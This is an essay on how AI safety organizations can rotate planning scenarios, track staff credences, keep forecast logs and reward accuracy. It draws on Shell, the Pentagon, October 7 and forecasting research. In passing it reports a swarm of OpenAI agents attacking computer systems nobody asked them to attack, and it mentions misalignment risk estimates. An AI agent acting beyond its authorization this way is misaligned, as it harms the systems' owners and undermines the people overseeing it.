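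The government's part is harder to examine. By September 2024 the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had refused to create an independent national commission like Agranat's. In June 2026 the High Court ruled that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, had no authority to examine core questions of foreign and security policy. It stopped four of his audits of October 7 and let four others continue, as Shafir (2026) reported in the newspaper Globes. The ruling makes it harder for the Comptroller to test the explanation that Jones and Pinfold favor.

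According to the Army Radio report, Aman is enlarging the devil's advocate unit, extending its authority to the whole directorate and raising its head to brigadier general, the rank of Aman's other senior officers. JNS's *IDF overhauls Arabic, Islamic training after Oct. 7 failures* reports that the military has confirmed a different reform, new training in Arabic and Islam for all intelligence personnel. If the changes to the unit go ahead, its staff will be able to read the work of people like the sergeant, which could make their warnings more specific. The head's higher rank may also get those warnings a better hearing, but neither change would require a director to answer them.

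The army has gone further and tried to rely less on judging its enemies correctly. In October 2026 Zamir presented conclusions from the investigations to senior commanders. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to strengthen reserves, border communities after Oct. 7 review, chief says* reports that the army will now prepare for what an enemy can do instead of what analysts think it intends. Under this rule, the army would have had to defend against Jericho Wall even if everyone believed Hamas was deterred. The army has also more than doubled the forces it keeps on alert and in reserve.

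Zamir called a surprise war the army's "reference scenario". That is a sensible planning scenario after 2023, but officers who train for a surprise war every year could come to believe that one is always about to start. They could then expect an attack from an enemy that isn't planning one, which would be as bad a misreading as their predecessors' failure to expect a real attack. The army intends to review its threat scenarios every six months, and it can use those reviews to check whether the scenarios still fit the evidence.

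## Changing the planning scenario on a schedule

An organization can keep several planning scenarios, base each planning round on a different one, and see which of its projects would still be worth doing. A team that planned for short timelines this year would plan for long ones next year, even if its beliefs hadn't changed. If the organization instead kept one scenario and reviewed it every six months, it would still spend the months in between thinking about that scenario.

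No AI safety organization appears to have publicly described changing its planning scenario on a fixed schedule. The best evidence comes from Shell, the Pentagon, and experiments on what happens when people imagine a future in detail.

### Rotating, splitting the budget, and playing it safe

Suppose a team is choosing among three projects, using scenarios that differ in when AI takes over all the research at a leading AI company. The team scores each project from 0 to 10 for how much a year's work on it would achieve in each scenario, so the scores already include leverage.

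| Project | By the end of 2029 (20%) | 2030 to 2039 (50%) | 2040 or later (30%) | Average weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring today's AI systems | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Training new researchers | 0 | 5 | 9 | 5.2 |
| Independent testing of AI models | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |

If the team plans only on the earliest date, it will choose monitoring, which has the lowest average score. If it trusts its credences and can afford only one project, it should train researchers. If it wants a tolerable result whatever happens, it would choose independent testing, which never scores below 4. The team could also split its budget among the three.

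In each round of the rotation, the team asks which projects it would keep if that round's scenario were true, without choosing one scenario over the others. If the team keeps every project that scores 4 or more, it keeps monitoring in one round, training in two, and testing in all three.

The choice is quite sensitive to the 20% credence in the earliest date. If that credence rises above about 27%, with the rest still divided five to three between the later dates, testing has a higher average than training. Above about 37%, monitoring has the highest average. A team that mistook a 43% decision weight for its credence would therefore fund monitoring, which has the lowest average at 20%, instead of training, which has the highest. A round spent on long timelines would at least make someone ask why the training program had been dropped.

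If the team moved its whole budget every round, it would cancel the training program one year and try to restart it the next. It makes more sense to rotate only the scenario that staff study and keep setting the budget by credence and leverage. When a project fails a round, its owner can defend it in writing, and "This is worth nothing if AI comes by 2029, but we think that is only 20% likely" is a good defense.

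Splitting the budget does less to prevent scenario capture, since a group that works permanently on one scenario can come to believe it while other groups come to believe theirs. The cautious choice avoids relying on any one scenario, but it gives up half a point of expected value in the table. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for a team that doesn't trust its own credences.

### What Shell's planners were trying to do

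Shell's use of scenarios in the 1970s made the method famous, and much of its reputation comes from Wack, who ran the work. In *Scenarios* (1985), he recalls that Shell had planned on a single six-year forecast. An early experiment at its French company combined two uncertainties, how much natural gas would be available and whether France would open up its oil market. The four resulting scenarios led only to obvious strategies that contradicted each other. Shell's top managers didn't dispute the next set of scenarios, but they couldn't see what to do about those either.

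The planners then studied each oil-exporting country's interests and found that none had both very large reserves and a use for all the money it could earn by pumping them quickly. They therefore expected exporters to limit production and prices to rise sharply. In September 1972 they presented six scenarios. Three assumed a disruption in supply around 1975 and differed in how companies and governments responded. The other three assumed there would be enough oil, and the planners used them mainly to show how implausible that was. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, required exploration to succeed in every oil province at once. Shell's own explorers gave each province about a 30% chance of success, so even three independent provinces had less than a 3% chance of all succeeding.

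Shell asked its main refining and marketing companies to test their strategies against two of the disruption scenarios and one in which the world muddled through. Over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers were acting on the scenarios. He concluded that he should focus on changing how managers saw the world instead of on writing a good document. In the 1973 scenarios, the planners treated the disruption as certain. They added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and 15 years, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The oil embargo that began that October persuaded most of the remaining doubters.

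Wack therefore wanted managers to believe the planning scenario, whereas an AI safety organization would rotate scenarios to prevent that belief. He had good reasons, since his team had studied the exporters' interests country by country. But his planners had designed most of the 1972 alternatives to look implausible. An AI safety team could easily do the same to long timelines by writing a scenario in which AI progress stops because three unlikely things happen at once, and then feel that it had considered the alternative. The phantom scenarios are a better model, and a team that plans on 2029 can apply them by asking what it would regret if the same events came in 2034 or 2044.

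There is little independent evidence that the scenarios improved Shell's decisions. The historian Jenny Andersson, who worked in Shell's scenario archives at Oxford, describes considerable hyperbole in the management literature after Wack's articles appeared, and says his disciple Peter Schwartz continued the "mythologization" (*Ghost in a Shell*, 2020). Schwartz is also the source of the story about Shell's planners watching for Gorbachev. Economic historians paid by Shell wrote the company's official history. Andersson thinks Shell also used the scenarios to counter the idea, popular with both oil exporters and environmentalists, that oil was a limited resource.

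None of this shows that the scenarios failed. In Harvard Business Review (2013), Angela Wilkinson and Roland Kupers argue that Shell's scenarios were never really about predicting the future. That reasonably answers the criticism that many didn't come true, but it leaves few ways to find out whether the scenarios helped.

Small experiments offer some support. In the early 1990s Paul Schoemaker found that working through scenarios led business students to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps people who are usually overconfident. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that management students who used scenario planning made better decisions in a case exercise and were less swayed by how the problem was worded. A test of rotation would have to follow an organization for years, and neither study did this.

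### The Pentagon's two wars

American defense planning shows how a scenario can become fixed even if nobody thinks it is likely. In 1993 the Defense Department's Bottom-Up Review examined what forces the country needed after the Cold War. Its planners used two illustrative wars, an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia and a North Korean attack on South Korea, and warned that neither was a prediction. They estimated that one such war would take four or five Army divisions and ten Air Force fighter wings. To fight two at nearly the same time, they recommended ten active divisions and 20 wings, including reserve wings.

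Being able to fight the two wars then became the standard forces had to meet. A general who wanted to keep a division could point out that the country couldn't fight two wars without it, and anyone who wanted to spend the money on something else had to argue against the whole strategy. The department kept the standard when it reviewed its plans in 1997. Later that year, the National Defense Panel, a group of outside experts set up by Congress, said the standard had been useful for deciding which forces to keep after the Cold War but was becoming an obstacle to preparing for different threats.

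In 2001 the US Department of Defense announced that it would plan more around what enemies could do and less around particular wars. But in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department's shared scenarios and data were cumbersome. It also found that the armed services' analyses still mostly stayed close to the forces they already planned to have and didn't test key assumptions.

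Asking officers for their probabilities every year wouldn't have revealed this, because they could have kept defending the forces needed for two simultaneous wars while still thinking such wars unlikely. An AI safety team may have the same problem if six of its 14 projects deal with short timelines and everyone starts to think of them as the six short-timelines positions. If credence in short timelines falls to 8%, somebody will have to argue for closing four of them. A planning round based on another scenario gives people a routine occasion to make that argument, but it achieves nothing if those positions are exempt.

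### How imagining a future changes its probability

The main danger of rotating scenarios is that staff have to imagine each one in some detail, and imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did.

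An experiment that Lee Ross and colleagues published in 1977 is closer to what a planning team does. They gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. People who had explained an event thought it more likely, even when they knew beforehand that the researchers didn't know whether it had happened. A team that writes "Suppose AI automates research in 2029. How did it happen?" may likewise come to think the scenario more likely, even if it labels the scenario hypothetical.

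Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, but the typical estimate for the two together was more than three times as high.

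Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely if the event is hard to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that trying to picture an invented disease with vague symptoms lowered people's estimates of their chance of catching it, while picturing one with familiar symptoms raised them. A world in which AI arrives in 2045 is much harder to picture than one in which it arrives in 2029, which would probably have many of the same companies and much of the same technology as today. A round on long timelines might therefore make them seem less likely to staff, which would defeat its purpose.

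In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock described testing scenario exercises on experts. Specialists on Canada and Japan worked through several detailed futures, including Quebec's separation from Canada, and gave each a probability. Only one of the futures could happen, but the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among flexible thinkers, who were otherwise Tetlock's better forecasters. They became less accurate by giving too much probability to dramatic changes that never came. The Good Judgment Project later taught its volunteers to watch for both errors.

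An obvious fix is to scale the probabilities down until they add up to one. A 1994 study by Tversky and Derek Koehler shows what this can and can't do. They asked students how likely various causes were for a randomly chosen American death.

| Cause of death | Asked as one category | Sum when asked in parts | Sum after scaling to 100% | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 58% | 73% | 58% | 92% |
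| Unnatural | 32% | 53% | 42% | 8% |

The parts added up to 126%. Dividing each answer by 1.26 makes them add up to 100%, but the estimate for unnatural deaths is still about five times their true share.

Scaling credences to total 100% works best when people have inflated every scenario in the same proportion, but rotation tends to inflate one at a time. Suppose a team's credences are 20%, 50% and 30%, and a round on the 20% scenario doubles its odds, raising it to 33%. The credences now total 113%, and scaling them back to 100% lowers the inflated one only to about 29%, which leaves roughly 70% of the error. It is safer to collect credences before each round and use those for the budget until the next one.

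Some evidence supports rotation. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had explained one outcome favored it less if they then explained a plausible alternative. Two or three scenarios are therefore probably better than one, but a long list may produce the kind of inflation that Tetlock found, and Wack came to think that six scenarios had been far too many.

An organization can also use rotation to measure how much planning on a scenario distorts beliefs about its likelihood. One team could plan on short timelines while another plans on long ones, and then they could swap. Suppose the team planning on short timelines gives them a 34% probability and the other gives them 22%. After the swap, the team now planning on short timelines gives them 34% and the other gives them 26%. The gap is 12 points before the swap and 8 after it, or 10 on average. News that reaches both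 teams and any lasting difference between them cancel out in this average. Small teams would need several swaps to be sure, and beliefs left over from the previous round would make the effect look smaller than it is.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's 2023 statement of its views on AI safety describes three scenarios for how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and the company's job in each. If safety is easy, the company expects to speed up the benefits of AI and perhaps help policymakers deal with misuse and shifts in power. If safety is hard but achievable, the company's job is to find safe ways of training AI and spread them. If it is essentially impossible, the job is to collect evidence of this and sound the alarm. Anthropic calls this a portfolio approach. It is closer to splitting a budget than to rotating scenarios, because the company pursues all three jobs at once.

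Anthropic doesn't seem to have formally revised the three scenarios, but some of its staff have updated their own probabilities. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a 2025 document for colleagues, Evan Hubinger revises estimates he made in early 2024. He had given a 5 to 10% chance that scaling up a model's initial training on text would by itself cause catastrophic misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He lowered this to 1 to 5%. His largest estimate, 20 to 25%, was for the danger from training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods. He still considered this the most worrying possibility because companies had done too little such training to learn much about it.

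Some researchers have become much more optimistic. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But Jan Leike of Anthropic told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet.

Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. If so, good behavior by today's models is nearly as likely in the pessimistic scenario as in the optimistic one, so it is weak evidence for either. Signposts would also be of limited use, because a clear warning might come very late. That is a good reason to schedule times for staff to return to the pessimistic scenario, even when nothing has gone wrong.

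In September 2026 Amodei said he wanted to slow the improvement of AI models because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The 2023 document had mentioned halting AI progress only for a "near-pessimistic" scenario, though slowing down is a much milder step. In November Amodei objected to treating the chance of an AI disaster as fixed, because it depends on what developers and governments do. Anthropic may now think the worse scenarios are more likely, or it may think slowing down is worthwhile in all of them. Publishing a probability for each scenario would help outsiders tell which.

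Other groups also publish several scenarios at once. Anthropic released three for the economy in September 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), these scenarios leave out policy responses and possible catastrophes. The European think tank CFG developed a set of AI scenarios with help from outside experts. An organization can publish three scenarios while quietly planning on its favorite, since publishing them is much easier than planning on each one.

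### Broad timelines

Toby Ord argues against settling on one date in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of technological progress. He also divides Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts by US presidential term. It gives 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that, and 24% to later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability.

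Ord thinks governments and academics should do more to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging against it and started betting on it. He thinks longer projects can still be worthwhile. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

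One commenter agreed with much of this but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. They gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. If that would make a book useless, the book has only half its expected value, so part of the disagreement is about when automation will happen. They also argued that work on short timelines has more leverage, that people think more clearly about near and concrete problems, and that such work is usually still useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes early.

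The claim about transfer matters most for rotation. If it is right, most short-timelines projects will still look worthwhile in a round that assumes long timelines, and the organization loses little by concentrating on them. In the table of three projects, monitoring doesn't hold up under long timelines, but those scores are invented. A team could check the claim on its real projects in an afternoon. Another reader doubted the claim because AI companies have used short timelines to justify pushing the technology forward, which does harm if AI would otherwise have come late.

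### From AI 2027 to AI 2040

The AI Futures Project might seem to have changed its planning scenario. After *AI 2027*, its researchers spent most of a year on another long scenario, *AI 2040*, and published it in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that a delay would give society more time to prepare.

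The later date doesn't mean the group expects slower progress. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the governments hadn't acted, and Plan A describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. A reader who knows only the two titles could easily conclude that the forecast had moved by 13 years. The group reduces the risk of confusing itself by publishing separate updates of its forecasts. Those forecasts moved earlier during 2026, so writing about 2040 evidently didn't make its members expect AI to come late. This is a weak test, though, because the scenario assumes rapid progress and the year's news strongly suggested that AI would come early.

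A commenter on the announcement noticed that the scenario implicitly assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of superintelligence and the race with China by 2028. The commenter thought it more likely that the US government would take over the AI companies. A planning round that assumes such a takeover might be more informative than one that changes only the date. Timelines are the easiest assumption to vary, but an organization can also come to take for granted who will control AI or which country will lead.

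### The cost in focus and specialization

Rotation uses a lot of staff time if people change jobs with the scenario. If a researcher needs six months to become useful on a new subject, an organization that moves people every year loses half their work, and one that moves them every three years loses a sixth. Such an organization would also struggle to hire people who want to become experts. Rotating only the planning exercise takes far less time. Four people working on it for one month a year would use about 1% of the time of a staff of 30.

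Even then, changing the scenario takes some attention away from current work. A manager who has just persuaded a team that its work is urgent may not welcome a month of meetings about a scenario in which it isn't. Writing a scenario in enough detail to plan on also takes time. The AI Futures Project worked on Plan A for a year, although a few pages would be enough for most organizations.

Suppose a team rotates through three scenarios, using one each year. If its 2027 scenario is that AI arrives by the end of 2029, the team won't return to that scenario until 2030, after the deadline has passed. To avoid this, the team can use scenarios with early deadlines more often or hold a short round every four months.

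A small organization might reasonably specialize in one scenario and leave rotation to its funder, which can support other groups that work on the rest. Ord, too, is mainly concerned with the field's whole portfolio of work. But the funder will then get much of its information about each scenario from people who have spent years on it, and should expect many of them to think their own scenario is the likely one.

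## Running these practices in an AI safety organization

An organization could run all five practices together using less than 2% of its staff time. The research group in the example below is invented, as are its hours, dates and results. It has 20 people and, like the teams in earlier examples, a 20% credence in short timelines and a leverage of three.

### One year in a group of 20

In January 2027, before anyone mentions the budget, each person privately writes down how likely it is that AI systems will do all the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2029. The median estimate is 20%. The group then discusses leverage, calculates a decision weight of 43%, and puts nine people on short-timelines projects. Six people spend an afternoon checking the plan's assumptions and record eight of them in a register, each with an owner. Six people also start forecasting 40 questions for the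 log, and nine researchers at other organizations agree to answer the January question every quarter.

The director writes down in advance two triggers that will force a review. The first is a signpost from the register. The second is the staff median moving at least ten points further since January than the outsiders' median, counting only people who answered both times. If individual answers vary by 15 points between rounds, chance alone would set off the second trigger in roughly one round in five. The group accepts these false alarms because a review takes only 36 hours and a higher threshold would miss more real drift.

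In April both medians have risen by two or three points, and no review begins. By July two people have left and two have joined. The 18 who answered both times now have a median of 36%, while the outsiders' median is 25%, so the gap is 11 points and the review begins.

The owner of the short-timelines assumption has a week to write a one-page note on why people's answers changed, using the reasons they gave privately with those answers. Most cite a new estimate of how much AI is speeding up research, which the outsiders had also seen. Four admit they had been thinking of the 43% in the budget. To justify the gap between their answers and the outsiders', the staff would need further evidence that is about 1.7 times as likely under short timelines as under long ones, and nobody can name any. When the 18 people answer again, their median is 28%.

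The director then has two weeks to reply in writing to all staff and the board. The reply must either accept the new figure and name the evidence for it, or reject it and say which figure the group will use instead. In Israel in 2023, by contrast, the devil's advocate's warnings reached the country's leaders, but apparently nobody had to answer them. The review can change the credence behind the budget, the leverage, the list of projects or the wording of the question, but not anyone's recorded answer. The director may also decide that the staff are right and the outsiders are behind, provided the reply says why.

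The director accepts 28%, which gives a decision weight of 54% and moves two people to short-timelines projects, bringing the total on those projects to 11. At 36%, the total would have been 13.

In August, two people record their credences, then spend three weeks planning as if no leading company will have AI doing all of its research before 2040. One of them expects this. They propose ending two projects and starting a training program. The director funds the program, keeps one of the two projects, and explains that decision in writing.

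In October everyone gives their probabilities again. A week later the whole group spends a day planning for a different future, in which the US government takes over the leading AI companies in 2028. Four projects turn out to need commercial access to those companies' models. Nobody had written down the assumption that this access would continue, so it becomes the ninth entry in the register.

By December, 28 of the 40 questions have resolved. The forecasts leaned seven points toward short timelines, which could easily be luck with so few questions. The group carries the log into the next year.

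| Practice | Illustrative time | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption register | Six people for three hours, plus six hours of writing | 24 |
| Quarterly probabilities | 20 people for half an hour and a coordinator for five hours, four times | 60 |
| Forecast log | Six people for ten minutes a question, plus an hour to write and resolve each | 80 |
| Team on the neglected scenario | Two people for three 40-hour weeks | 240 |
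| Planning day | 20 people for six hours | 120 |
| One review | 12 hours for the owner, four for the director, one for each of the 20 staff | 36 |
| Total | | 560 |

If each person works 1,800 hours a year, this is about 1.6% of the group's time. The review stopped two people from moving to projects that the group had no good reason to prefer. If the move would have wasted more than about 16% of their work over the following year, the practices saved more time than they took. In a year without a review, the practices would need some other benefit to justify the time, and the two-person team is the obvious place to cut hours.

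A more thorough process can take far more time and expertise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports that completing one risk model took up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills. A group that tried to do this for all eight entries in its register would probably give up within a few months.

### Using AI forecasters as the outsiders

Few small organizations could persuade nine busy researchers to answer their questions every quarter, but AI forecasts are much easier to get. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of work by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that the 15 best prize-winning bots in one tournament cost about $1.40 a question. At that price, forecasts on all 40 questions in the log would cost $56.

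Forecasting bots are also accurate. Wilson reported on December 1, 2026 that professionals led the best bots by only 0.26 points a question in Metaculus's summer tournament, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and choosing the right bots matters a great deal, since a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) likewise found that the average of many AI models had about twice the Brier score of an active prediction market (lower is better).

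In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, the best of them from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own test. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this comparison becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new superforecaster round for the fall. Metaculus's comparison avoids this problem because the professionals and the bots forecast the same new questions.

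Both tests use questions that resolve fairly soon, so they are a good reason to trust AI forecasts about next spring's test scores but a much weaker reason to trust a forecast about who will be doing AI research at the end of 2029.

On that longer question, AI systems may largely repeat what the staff have already read. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0 to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing published estimates.

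An AI safety group that found its own median close to the models' 10% would therefore have learned very little, especially if its staff had written some of the text the models were trained on. Kauk found, however, that more expensive models gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. That might mean that more capable models estimate the danger more accurately, but price is only a rough measure of capability.

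Asking models from several companies does little to solve this. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions to GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of any two. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. These models are old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but nothing suggests that their remaining mistakes are independent.

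Spiro also found that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. If a team words every question so that "yes" fits short timelines, the AI's errors would lean the same way as the staff's and could hide their bias. The team can word half its questions the other way and reverse those answers before calculating the lean.

The group in the example would do best to use AI forecasts for its log, where it can score them, and to treat AI systems' answers about 2029 as a summary of the published debate. Staff should also answer the quarterly survey before they consult an AI system. If everyone asks the same model first, the survey will mostly reflect that model's answers.

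### Rewarding accuracy or good reasoning

The group also has to decide what to praise people for. It can hold forecasters accountable for accuracy or for process, meaning how well they reasoned. Tetlock and Mellers note in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that the American rules for intelligence analysis emphasize process. Analysts can't control events, and it seems unfair to punish someone for careful work that turned out wrong.

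*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best experiment, which took place in the fourth year of the forecasting tournament that the Good Judgment Project had entered. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to be told that their scores would depend on accuracy, on process, or equally on both. Everyone first took 90 minutes of training. Half of the process score was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and citing links. For the other half, forecasters outside the experiment rated how useful each person's written reasons were. That year's tournament ran for ten months and included 137 questions.

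| Forecasters were accountable for | Brier score of their average forecast | How often their reasons changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

These Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are about twice what they would be on the scale used so far. The group accountable for accuracy did best, and its lead over the process group was larger on questions that opened later in the year. The differences between individuals were smaller, and Chang and colleagues couldn't distinguish people accountable for both from people accountable only for accuracy.

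Forecasters who reported using the training's guidelines were more accurate in every group. But the people with the strongest incentive to use them were the least accurate. Perhaps some of them followed the guidelines to earn points rather than to get the answer right.

But the process group wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed their forecasts after reading an explanation, they became more accurate about 85% of the time, whichever group the writer belonged to. Staff would therefore learn less from one another if their organization scored only accuracy.

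People who weren't accountable for anything did much worse than a group accountable for accuracy, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 (lower is better). This comparison is weaker, because the unaccountable group received no training or feedback and the researchers say the two groups weren't well matched. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, since untrained forecasters elsewhere in the experiment did about as well as trained ones.

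Other research gives less support for a general rule. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found no significant difference overall between accountability for results and accountability for process. Accountability for accuracy or results worked better on complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation, and accountability for process worked better on simple ones, by almost a full standard deviation. The tasks varied widely, from negotiating a sales contract to thinking up products, and one of the nine experiments was the forecasting tournament. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* found that having to explain one's method made no difference to accuracy.

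Forecasting AI is a complex task, so these results support counting accuracy when the group judges its staff. They don't justify paying bonuses for accuracy, because one person's score for one year would be mostly noise. Over 135 questions, the gap between the accuracy and process groups was 3.6 times its standard error. Over the 28 questions that resolved in the example, the same gap would be only about 1.6 times its standard error, even with hundreds of forecasters on each side.

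Bonuses would also encourage people to game the score. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, who earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, changed the timing of shipments to produce those increases. Forecasters could add easy questions, or persuade whoever keeps the log that a missed prediction was "just off on timing". If they compete with one another, they may also withhold useful information. Scoring the team as a whole reduces that temptation.

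Another excuse is more tempting for people who work on AI risk. An analyst who overestimates a danger can say that this was the right mistake to make, because underestimating it would have been much worse. In a group that uses decision weights, the weights already account for leverage, so raising the probability for that reason counts it twice.

The group could reasonably give equal attention to accuracy over several years and to the quality of written reasons, as the tournament did for forecasters who were accountable for both. It should also publicly credit anyone whose unpopular forecast came true. Tetlock and Mellers argue that accuracy scores can protect dissenters, because someone whom colleagues dismiss as careless can still be proved right. In the example, the employee who gives short timelines a 5% probability may have to wait until 2030 to be proved right on that question, but the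 log could show within a year that they were right about several smaller ones.

### Pressures that undo the practices

Hiring can bring the bias back faster than a review removes it. If the two people who joined the example group in spring both expected short timelines, they would have raised its median without appearing in the comparison that triggers a review. The coordinator can ask new employees for their probabilities on the day they accept the job, before they have read the group's strategy. After a few years, comparing the average answers of people who joined and people who left would show whether recruitment favors one scenario.

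A funder can make a review pointless by not letting the group act on it. If a grant pays for nine people to work on short timelines, the director may still be unable to reassign any of them after lowering the group's credence in short timelines to 10%. When applying, the group could ask for more flexibility, such as permission to reassign up to a third of the funded staff after a written review. If the funder refuses, the group at least learns that the funder wants work on the scenario regardless of how likely the group thinks it is.

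Public commitments are harder to change than private plans. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models. Many people understood earlier versions as a promise to pause development under certain conditions, even if competitors didn't. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led the rewrite accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". They had pushed for the change for about a year and thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

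Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Both views could be right, since the requirements may have become counterproductive and people who chose jobs or policies because of them would still have reason to feel misled. An organization that expects its views to change can give people less reason to feel misled by publishing its credence, the date, and the evidence that would lead it to revise the commitment. If it revises the commitment for a reason it never mentioned, critics will reasonably suspect it did so for convenience.

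Secrecy limits who can criticize a plan. Anthropic publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals, partly to protect intellectual property and partly to avoid helping attackers. The full version is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors. These readers are mostly people who chose to work at Anthropic, so they are unlikely to include a critic who thinks the whole approach is mistaken.

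Outside reviewers with confidential access are a partial remedy. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. The 20-person group could do something similar by letting two people from other organizations read its full register each January. At least one of them should be someone who thinks the group's planning scenario is unlikely.

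### What organizations have disclosed

Some AI safety organizations have published parts of this cycle. On April 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met two of its roadmap's goals, launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Like a forecast log, a public list of goals with dated results lets outsiders see what the company missed. But the company controls whether it finishes a report, so meeting that kind of goal is only weak evidence that its assumptions about AI are correct. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 also has separate rules for choosing external reviewers, their access, and what a review must contain.

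OpenAI gave no probability for its planning date of March 2028. METR published a range with its estimate of Anthropic's progress, so other groups can use it to resolve their own forecasts. Open Philanthropy, a funder, has published scores for its grant forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, has published its members' medians and its grades for *AI 2027*.

These examples can't show how common the practices are. An organization might ask its staff for probabilities every quarter without disclosing it publicly, and it could have good reason to, since employees may answer less honestly if they expect the results to be published. A published policy doesn't show that people follow it either. The most informative thing an organization could disclose at little risk is a review that changed something, with the date, the old and new figures, and the reason.

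### What a group of five could keep up

A group of five can't spare two people for three weeks, and one enthusiastic member would probably end up keeping the log alone. The group could manage a one-page register and private probabilities every quarter. If each member spends two hours on the register in January and half an hour each quarter on their answers, and whoever collects the answers spends another hour each quarter, the total is 24 hours a year, or about 0.3% of the group's time.

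The ten-point trigger wouldn't work for such a small group, because random variation in five people's answers could easily move the median by eight points. Reading the written reasons is more useful. If two people say they now expect short timelines because of a particular result, the others can look it up. If nobody can remember why the number rose, the group should keep using the old number until somebody finds a reason.

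A friend at another organization should collect the answers, since five colleagues will easily recognize one another's. The group can use a public panel for its outside comparison, but such panels can be slow to anticipate change. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028. By July, several systems had roughly matched them.
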